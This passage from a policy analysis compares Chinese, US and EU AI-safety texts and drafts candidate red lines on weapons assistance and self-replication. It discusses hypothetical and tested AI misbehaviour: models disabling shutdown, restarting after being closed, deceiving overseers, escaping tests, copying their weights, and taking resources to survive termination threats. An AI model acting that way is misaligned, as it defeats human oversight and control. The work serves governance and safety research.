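The EU Code does better on testing than TC260's passage, which doesn't include a way for developers to check whether a model can still be interrupted or is hiding its abilities. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV, the state broadcaster, that the wider framework combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. This explains who would do the testing, but not what would count as a failure. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, from a technical centre under the CAC, acknowledged that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails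 was still missing.

The second question matters most for shared meaning, and its answer is the same for both texts. TC260 and the EU's drafters both describe something a model does, regardless of what its user wanted.

The checks also help to distinguish other passages that share a label. The clause on supply cut-offs describes a mechanism, but the danger comes from a foreign government, and no test of a model would reveal it. The commerce ministry's remark about human control includes no mechanism or test and doesn't mention a model's behaviour. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control" is only slightly more specific, so vagueness isn't limited to Chinese texts.

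This evidence can show whether engineers in Shanghai and London would look for the same fault, which is useful to a treaty drafter. It can't establish sincerity, because a committee can copy the description of a mechanism from a foreign laboratory's report without believing it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Governments may not need to mean exactly the same thing by their words to accept the same rule. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) notes that judges often agree on the result of a case, and on a narrow rule that explains it, while disagreeing about the underlying theory. Similarly, people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, because the species helps keep an ecosystem stable, or because it might one day yield a medicine.

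Sunstein distinguished this from the opposite case, in which people endorse an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. The drafters of a constitution can all accept "equality" and then argue for decades over whether it permits a particular policy. Agreeing only on the principle can be useful when a country needs a constitution quickly, but it leaves the hard decisions to others.

"AI must always be under human control" is an agreement of this abstract sort. Xi, the British government and Anthropic could all endorse it and still disagree about whether it justified an export ban. A rule that no model may disable its own shutdown script would be closer to what Sunstein recommended to judges. A Chinese official might support it because disobedient systems threaten social order, an American official because they threaten national security, and Zeng because he fears extinction,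 but all three would check the same log file to see whether a model had complied.

The parties therefore do not need shared reasons, but they do need to mean the same thing by "disable" and "shutdown". This weakens Colville's argument against narrow rules but not against broad ones, because the two governments differ over the words that broad rules use.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy. Some researchers work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, while others worry about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies and leave their deeper disagreement open. One of their examples was protecting public discourse and informed decision-making from AI systems.

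Researchers in democracies could probably cooperate on that. It would be about the worst place for Beijing and Washington to start, because the two governments disagree about which speech needs protection and from whom. Sunstein's method can work between states only on subjects where they want the same outcome.

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, including Zeng, argued that people usually underestimate how much distrust between East and West comes from misunderstandings rather than real differences over values. They also argued that countries can often agree on practical matters without agreeing on abstract principles. Their recommendations included translating important documents and exchanging researchers.

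Translation has helped, and TC260 now publishes its frameworks in English as well as Chinese. But translation can also make real disagreements clearer. An American official can read the clause on export controls, understand it, and still disagree with it.

In her proposals for the renewed talks between China and the United States, Xiao suggests starting with misuse by non-state actors, perhaps through voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. The two governments are likely to agree on such a list because they could draw it up without settling what AI safety means. Under the same heading, she includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation. Agreement is unlikely there because China's minister of state security and an American court would differ on what counts as disinformation.

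A common objection to incompletely theorized agreements is that they fail at the first disputed case, because parties with no reasons in common have no shared basis for settling what the wording leaves open. Suppose China and the United States forbid models from preventing their own shutdown. An agent's job is to keep a power station's software running. An operator closes the agent by mistake, and it restarts itself. A government that wanted the rule to keep people in charge would call this a breach, while one that wanted it for stability might say the agent had done its job. Each would also be tempted to choose the reading that favoured its own companies.

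An agreement can survive such cases, though the objection is correct that they will come. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing that missile defence was a way to save lives, while American officials argued that it would speed up the arms race. The two countries nevertheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five years later.

In the 1980s the United States complained that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The treaty nonetheless stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

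The two countries had a standing commission to handle disputes and satellites that could photograph the radar. AI has no equivalent of the satellite photograph, and the institutions that deal with it are weak. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". By that reasoning, the disputed restart would be dangerous mainly because nobody had the authority and expertise to rule on it.

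Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to discuss malfunctions of frontier systems. The group could work through cases like the restarted agent before they happened and publish its answers. Judges who disagree about theory already work much like this, comparing a new case with earlier ones. The process would be slow, and either government could reject an answer it disliked, but negotiators who couldn't agree on the reasons would have some agreed examples to argue from.

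## What governments have signed, refused and done

Xiao's technical group would need both governments to sign its answers. Since Bletchley, China and the United States have each had several chances to sign a common text on AI, and they have accepted some and refused others. Those choices are a useful check on the shared wording, because a government can share a fear and still refuse to sign a statement about it. But there are only a few cases, and the United States changed presidents partway through.

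### Seoul and Lima, 2024

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a statement on AI safety in Seoul on 22 May 2024. They recognised severe risks from models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without explicit human approval. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe. The statement scores 2 on all four dangers, so it is much closer to a draft red line than the Bletchley Declaration is. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

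Beijing didn't explain its decision in any detail. It may have disliked the content, since TC260's first framework, four months later, had clauses on weapons and self-replication but none on systems that deceive their testers. It is at least as likely that China didn't want to join a process that others had started to run. The day before, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had met without China and agreed to link their work on AI safety science.

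Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI, made separate commitments in Seoul. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a framework explaining them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. That is nearly a prohibition, but it scores 2, like the EU Code, because each company chooses its own thresholds. METR's 2025 list of companies that had published such a framework had twelve names, none of them Chinese.

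In September 2024 Seoul hosted a summit on military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that called for human control and involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text.

Two months later, on 16 November, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. China had declined to endorse very similar wording in the blueprint, which 60 countries supported. The Lima wording was narrower, though, because the blueprint also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision. An AI system that analyses radar data for a commander could fall under the blueprint but not the Lima statement.

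In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge from an industry alliance whose secretariat is at CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and study frontier risks. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledge does not include a promise to hold a model back. Far more Chinese companies signed it than signed in Seoul, probably in part because the request came from a Chinese industry alliance.

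### Paris and Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement didn't give enough practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The statement had no passages on loss of control, self-replication, deception of overseers or weapons assistance, so neither government could have been objecting to those.

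India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It announced that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the final declaration, this time including China, the United States and Britain. The declaration is voluntary and deals mainly with access to AI, skills and economic benefits. It supports secure and trustworthy AI in general terms but, like the Paris statement, scores 0 on all four dangers.

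The United States signed without changing its position on international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Delhi summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Earlier that month, the United States and China had both declined to sign the declaration of a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

### One agreement, two official accounts

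Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its list of results late on the evening of the 25th, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the main phrases from the American list, and *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (The Tribune, 2026) summarises the rest. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) contains the Chinese list.

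| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

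Apart from the names, the two accounts of the dialogue and the channel are almost identical, so officials presumably agreed on the wording in advance. Neither account mentions any of the four dangers or defines an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other.

The disagreement over the name was polite. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further. NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reported the same statement but wrote that Beijing "valued" the American term, which sounds more like agreement. China still uses "artificial intelligence" when stating its own position.

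AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and some campaigners want to ban them. The White House uses the word so broadly that a treaty banning superintelligence could also apply to simple AI such as spam filters.

China and the United States had held a first AI dialogue shortly before the summit. The Chinese commerce ministry announced it, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places it within the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the *United Daily News* article *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Diplomats and security officials had led the unsuccessful Geneva meeting of 2024.

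Moving AI into the trade talks has an advantage, since those talks are held regularly and have the leaders' attention. But it also puts AI safety alongside tariffs and chips, so either side could withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on the other issues.

### What would count as an incident

If an American company found that its agents had broken out of a test, it would have to tell its own government before a warning could reach Beijing. Officials would then have to judge the event serious enough to pass on, and someone in Beijing with technical knowledge would have to receive the message.

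In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo similarly argues that both governments would need domestic reporting systems before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Li Qi and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*, argue that these domestic systems are missing. No US federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, though some states have passed their own reporting laws. Two bills that would have changed federal law have stalled in Congress. China has had rules on reporting serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but they weren't written for a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

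The experts VOA interviewed also disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a third version in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, writing that both sides would need to know at once about any model that got out of control or escaped (失控、逃逸).

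The July intrusion at Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's and Yuyuan Tantian's tests, but perhaps not Chan's. VOA also mentions an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health portal. Triolo's test would not have required a call in that case, because neither China nor the United States was the victim. Australia also isn't connected to the channel.

Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the two sides should use the November talks to define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. It said they should also agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't comply. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the outlet that time had been very short in September and that specific questions were left for November. The article isn't an official position,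 but outlets like this one often show what Beijing is willing to have discussed in public.

Bessent listed similar topics. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Officials on both sides were therefore willing to name some of the dangers as subjects for discussion, even though they were not in the agreed text.

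Both governments also have to be willing to use a channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A warning about a runaway model would be most useful during a period of tension like that one.

### November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that Washington also expected to "exchange best practices" on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet *Caixin*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging practices would be much easier because it would not require anyone to change their own.

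Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account kept Trump's own term, "super intelligence" (超级智能), which he listed with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't include this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

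The first rule would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the other two might cover only the decision to start a war. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "human control", since an officer is involved even when approving a machine's recommendation without reading it.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. But it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has mentioned in public, and this one shouldn't be treated as equivalent to the Lima agreement.

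The *United Daily News* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It isn't yet clear whether that round went ahead as planned or produced a text. The September agreement on the dialogue and the channel was the latest wording on AI that both governments had published before that round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

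### Washington's accord and Beijing's United Nations

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Three days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

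The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Li and Hedlin point out that the companies promise to identify and fix safety problems but don't have to notify a regulator or meet a reporting deadline. The Super Intelligence Force, a separate government body that isn't a regulator, is working on a reporting system.

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA also quotes him as calling it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and saying "we have to watch it". He objects to other countries having a say in how American companies deal with the danger, but doesn't deny that it exists.

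China takes nearly the opposite position on the forum. Yeni Şafak reports that Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, welcomed the dialogue with Washington on 28 September and, in the same answer, called for a central UN role. The UN suits China because every country has a vote in the General Assembly, most members are developing countries, and many of them want the access to technology that China's plans offer. Other countries also can't leave China out of a meeting there, the way they did for the testing agreement at Bletchley.

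China does not consistently favor the UN. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and it was also willing to negotiate an incident channel with one other country. It seems to want a forum where it helps set the agenda, and the UN is the largest of several such forums.

China and the United States still backed each other's AI resolutions at the UN in 2024. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. But in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the membership of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

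### The danger or the forum

| Date | Text | China | United States | Content on the four dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Control in general terms |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Did not sign | Signed | All four |
| Nov 2024 | Lima statement | Agreed | Agreed | None; covers nuclear launch decisions |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Signed | Refused | None |
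| Feb 2026 | Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed | None |
| Sept 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | None; refers to "incidents" |

China and the United States have accepted the same text when it was vague (Bletchley and Delhi), covered a single act (Lima), or only set up a way to talk. They have never both accepted a text that describes how a frontier model might go wrong.

Most of the refusals look like disagreements about the forum. China did not join the Seoul statement, but TC260 included two of the same dangers in its own framework that September. The text the United States refused in Paris didn't include the four dangers, so they can't have been the reason. On nuclear weapons, China turned down a multilateral text and accepted a bilateral one within ten weeks.

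The record does not show that only the forum matters. China has never accepted an intergovernmental text that names self-replication or deception of overseers, so nobody knows whether it would accept one in a forum it liked. The American record has a similar gap since January 2025. A better test would be to propose the Seoul ministers' sentences, unchanged, in the bilateral dialogue. If both sides refused them there, the forum would not explain the refusal.

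### Why the nuclear statement succeeded

The Lima statement is the closest the two governments have come to a shared red line on AI. It concerns a single act that everyone can recognise, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Only two parties had to agree, so there was no argument about what other summit members wanted, and neither had to let inspectors into its command centres.

Governments have little reason to cheat on this promise, unlike most promises made without inspection, because a government that secretly let an AI system launch its missiles would endanger itself first. It would respond slightly faster, but it could end up in a war that its own leaders hadn't chosen.

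That is also the basis of the main objection to the Lima statement, which is that it required neither side to give anything up. Neither government is known to have planned to hand the launch decision to a machine, and nobody dismantled a weapon or changed a budget because of the statement. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022.

The objection is largely right about 2024 but weaker about the future. The temptation to automate launch decisions could grow, and a promise not to do so is easier to make before anyone has built such a system. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving part of its nuclear force towards launching on warning of an attack, which leaves minutes to decide. The Soviet Union partly automated its launch process with Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, although by most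 accounts a few officers still had to act.

An American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment in May 2024, and China did not do so until November. Beijing seems to have thought its agreement was valuable, and may have been waiting for a concession or for a meeting at which agreeing would look good.

A more damaging criticism is that the statement leaves out the more likely danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If an AI system reported an attack with 99 per cent confidence and a president had five minutes to decide, the president would still control the decision in the sense that Xi and Biden affirmed.

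The nuclear example is also hard to copy for AI. Governments decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so they can keep their promise by giving orders to their own forces, and they do so mostly out of self-interest. Companies build frontier models, and their self-interest often favors breaking a similar promise. A company that skipped a test or hid a bad result might gain several months on its competitors. Its government might gain too, and the other side would have no way of knowing.

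## Drafting a single red line from the shared wording

The Lima statement covers an act that both presidents could recognise, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A red line for frontier AI would have to describe an act about as clearly. Most of the official wording describes worries and good intentions instead, but the wording is enough for a first draft if the drafter carefully chooses which danger to address.

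### The scores in one table

The table lists the force scores, with separate columns for weapons and cyberattacks. A dash means there is no score, which is different from a score of 0.

| Authority | Text | Human control | Self-replication or self-improvement | Deception of overseers | Weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Xi's Initiative, 2023 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Leader | Xi's Shanghai speech, 2026 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
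| Government plan | 2025 Action Plan | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Intergovernmental | Bletchley Declaration | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Intergovernmental | Seoul ministers (without China) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Standards body | TC260-003 | – | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Standards body | Framework 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Standards body | Framework 2.0 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| Standards body | Framework 3.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
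| Scientists | IDAIS-Beijing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scientists | IDAIS-Shanghai | – | – | 2 | – | – |
| Outside the order | EU Code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside the order | California's SB 53 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Chinese and Western bodies have both written about every danger in the table. Both score 2 on human control, weapons and cyberattacks. TC260 only names the risks of self-replication and deception, while the EU Code calls on companies to address them. Only the scientists in Beijing scored a 3 on any danger.

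The Chinese sources vary more in rank than in force. Xi has spoken about human control, but for the other dangers the highest-ranking Chinese source in the table is TC260's guidance. The American federal government currently offers less support for the shared wording, since President Trump rescinded the Biden order and the Seoul statement dates from the previous administration. SB 53 is the law of only one state.

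TC260's frameworks may do more than the word "guidance" suggests. In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that Framework 3.0 isn't mandatory but compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. 李 writes in an OhmyNews article on the framework that its contents pass into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and finally into companies' own risk grading. A danger that appears in the framework could therefore end up in binding rules.

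The table suggests that the most specific texts have the least authority, which is roughly true of the texts from China. Xi didn't describe how people might lose control, TC260 described a model that disables its own shutdown script, and the scientists in Beijing listed acts that no AI system should perform. This is partly due to length, since the Chinese text of Framework 3.0 runs to 48 pages and a head of state gives the subject a few sentences.

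The pattern has exceptions. SB 53 is an enforceable law with a threshold of 50 casualties. The Seoul ministers wrote about replication without human approval, and the Lima statement, made by two presidents, is very specific. China's national standard for generative AI also sets pass marks for chatbots' answers. Governments seem able to write precise rules once they know what they want companies to do. They may not have decided this for frontier dangers, or nobody may have offered them a test they trust.

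### Four requirements

A first red line between China and the West should meet four requirements:

1. Both sides already name the danger in texts of their own.
2. The drafters can define the forbidden thing well enough for two engineers to classify the same case the same way.
3. Somebody other than the developer can detect a breach.
4. Neither side has to give up something it is openly pursuing.

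The fourth requirement is a concession to politics, because governments that have never agreed on a description of how a frontier model might go wrong are unlikely to start with a rule that requires sacrifices. A rule that requires none may also change nothing, which was the main complaint about Lima.

According to the World Economic Forum, red lines can govern either harmful uses of AI by people or harmful behaviour by the AI system itself. Weapons assistance belongs mostly to the first type and self-replication to the second, so detecting a breach of each means looking for quite different things.

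| Candidate | Both sides name it | Can be defined | Can be detected | Costs neither side an open aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes, at 2 and 2 | Mostly | Partly, by testing before release | Mostly, but it could restrict open-weight models |
| Self-replication without approval | Yes, at 1 and 2 | Mostly | Partly, from network and server records | Yes |
| Deception of regulators | Yes, at 1 and 2, but the Chinese wording is recent | Partly | Poorly | Yes |
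| A general duty of human control | Yes, at 2 and 2 | No | No | Depends on the definition |

The general duty has the most senior supporters and is the easiest to sign, but it fails because its signatories don't have to mean the same thing by it. Chinese scientists have met the same problem. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng Yi, Guan and colleagues propose that AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight, so that people keep control of "critical decisions". They concede that the rule can't work without an operational definition of those decisions. Methods of assessment are also unsettled. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject for research.

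A strict definition of human control would also fail the fourth requirement. Companies in both countries are building agents that they market as needing less supervision. In the principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and Trump has ruled out slowing AI development. Requiring a person to approve every important step would conflict with both positions. Requiring only a signature at the end of the month would be compatible with them but would achieve very little.

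A ban on deceiving regulators would make a poor red line, mainly because breaches are hard to detect. Tests can catch clumsy deception, but a model that deceives well looks honest, so a government that found no breaches wouldn't know whether the rule was working.

It would be easier to forbid people to deceive. Negotiators could ban developers from knowingly giving a regulator false or incomplete results, and investigators could check compliance against emails and test records, as they do in other industries. The ban wouldn't stop a model from deceiving its own developer, but it would support either of the remaining candidates.

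### A clause on weapons

A one-sentence ban on weapons assistance could read:

> No developer may release a frontier AI system that would substantially increase the ability of non-state actors to design, synthesize, acquire or use biological or chemical weapons.

Nearly all of its words have a source.

| Words | Where they come from |
|---|---|
| "frontier AI" | Bletchley Declaration |
| "substantially increase the ability of … actors" | IDAIS-Beijing |
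| "non-state actors" | Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Seoul ministers |
| "design, synthesize, acquire or use" | Framework 1.0, which follows President Biden's order |
| "biological or chemical weapons" | The two conventions, which IDAIS-Beijing also cites |
| "No developer may release" | No government text; the nearest wording is in the companies' Seoul commitments |

Only the words that forbid something lack a government source. A negotiator could defend the rest of the sentence to either government by pointing to a document that it or its own standards committee has already accepted.

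China would have to add the actual prohibition. TC260's measures against weapons assistance, such as keeping sensitive data out of training sets, are only advice, and the national standard on generative AI no longer contains an earlier reference to chemical and biological weapons. China would need to restore that reference in a binding rule that includes a test. It would also have to accept that some models are too dangerous to publish as open weights, which is the part of the clause that would burden Chinese developers most.

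The United States would need a federal rule that forbids release, which SB 53 doesn't do even in California. The rule would also have to overcome Trump's objection to "globalist" regulation. It might do so if each government announced the same sentence as its own law, much as the United States and China each published their own account of the Lima meeting. The EU would have to replace each company's own criteria for acceptable risk with a common limit.

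A government could sign the clause and still evade it by exploiting several of its terms. The most obvious is "substantially", because an official could set the threshold just above what the country's best model can do, then raise it every year. "Release" may not cover a company that sells access to a few chosen customers, or a state laboratory that never publishes its model. "Non-state actors" leaves a government free to help its own weapons scientists, an exemption that may be necessary to get its signature, and governments could dispute whether the term covers contractors and state-owned companies.

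"Frontier" is a less obvious weakness. A model could be too dangerous to release in 2026 and fall outside the rule in 2028 simply because better models had appeared, even though it would help a terrorist just as much as before. Drafters should delete the word here, since the clause already identifies the dangerous systems by what they can do.

### A clause on self-replication

For self-replication, the wording from Beijing needs more surgery. A workable version might be:

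> No AI system may copy itself to another computer without explicit approval from both its operator and the owner of that computer.

The draft takes "no AI system", "copy … itself" and "without explicit human approval" from IDAIS, and the Seoul ministers also wrote about replication without explicit human approval. In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns about models that obtain permissions and outside resources "without authorisation" (不经授权), and these are much of what a runaway copy would need. The draft drops "be able to", so it forbids copying but not the ability to copy. It also drops self-improvement, which laboratories practise every day, and the puzzling requirement for human "assistance".

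The requirement for two approvals is new. A rule that relied only on the developer's permission would suit a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't know who is running it. A rule that relied only on the operator's permission would let a criminal authorise a downloaded model to spread across other people's machines. If the rule required both approvals, the criminal could still fill his own computers with copies, but the first copy on a stranger's server would be a breach.

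李 observes that American debates about AI risk focus on how powerful a model is, while Chinese rules focus on what an AI system does. If that's right, the weapons clause is closer in form to the American approach and the replication clause to the Chinese one, which might help negotiators who want to present the two together.

A red line on self-replication still has to define what counts as a copy. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the application code and the software environment it runs in. This definition is precise enough for an engineer to test.

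It's also easy to get round. A model wouldn't have made a complete replica if it moved its weights but used different application code, or if it compressed itself first and lost a little ability. IDAIS dealt with this by including new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but that phrase makes the red line cover self-improvement again. A narrower fix would be to count any working system that contains all or most of the original weights, including compressed or slightly modified versions.

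"Approval" is the other vague term. It could include a cloud company's terms of service that let customers' agents start new servers whenever they need to, or a box that an operator ticks to permit copying indefinitely. "Explicit" should rule out both, but only if the parties agree that approval must be for a particular copy or a limited number of copies.

China would have to move from naming the risk to forbidding it. It could conveniently do so in the mandatory national standard on agent safety that officials have begun to draft. The United States accepted the idea once, in Seoul, but has no federal rule on it now.

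A subtler difficulty is deciding when a government is responsible for an AI system's escape, since the system itself can't sign a treaty or be punished for breaking one. A model might escape even though its developer took every reasonable precaution. A sensible rule would be that the developer's government breaches the agreement if it fails to require precautions, hides an escape, or does nothing to stop the copies. Negotiators would need to write this down, because otherwise a government would have a strong reason to keep quiet about the first accident.

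Detection would depend on the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, long enough for a well-run company to notice. At the same speed, sending the weights of a model with 36 billion parameters would take about five minutes. After that, the owner of the receiving computer may be the only person able to find the copy.

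### Where a threshold could come from

Both drafts would score 3. To reach a 4, each would need a test, and the most developed Chinese proposal for one is a 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It combines analysis of where people deploy a model, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. The two organisations use that analysis to set a "red line" for an intolerable outcome and a "yellow line" that gives early warning of it.

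The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may deploy a green model as usual while monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Development or deployment of a red model has to stop until the developer has reduced the risk. This rule comes from a Chinese state-backed laboratory, and none of the Chinese government texts requires developers to stop. The companies whose models the laboratory tests haven't necessarily agreed to follow the rule.

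In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab reported results for 18 models, eight of them Chinese. No model crossed a red line.

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
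| Biological and chemical risks | Most may be yellow; the laboratory couldn't rule it out |

The laboratory also found newer models scoring gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, in persuasion, and in collusion between AI agents.

Going by the row on biological and chemical risks, a treaty that forbade the release of any model beyond the yellow line might have banned most of the models in the study, while one that used the red line would have banned none. METR's sample policy has a weapons threshold that most frontier models have probably passed, so a Chinese and an American expert could agree on the wording and still disagree about nearly every model on the market.

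A heading may also not match what its test measures. The 2025 test for "uncontrolled AI research" checked for models that appear to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. That behavior is closer to deception than to recursive self-improvement, so a treaty that adopted both the label and the threshold would test for the wrong thing.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update published in February 2026, covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2. It revises five of the seven areas but leaves out biological and chemical risks, so the laboratory's evidence on the danger best suited to a red line predates this update.

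For self-replication, Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which a model with limited resources faces repeated threats of termination. They looked for models that spread or take resources to survive, which is closer to a real escape than copying on request. For cyberattacks, they expanded their tests to 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of hacking challenges, the models solved the easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed lengthy planning.

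Their results on deception are more worrying for anyone who wants to write a fixed threshold. Models trained on data of which only 1 to 5 per cent was flawed became dishonest in unrelated subjects, so a model could pass its test and then behave differently after routine retraining. Liu and colleagues also found that telling agents to be careful gave only superficial protection against the bad habits they picked up from their own memories and tools. In either case, a certificate for the original model would be little guide to its later behaviour.

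In the abstract and introduction, Liu and colleagues don't repeat the 2025 claim that every model is below the red lines. A negotiator therefore shouldn't quote the older claim as if it covered the newer models, though the omission doesn't mean that one of them has crossed a red line.

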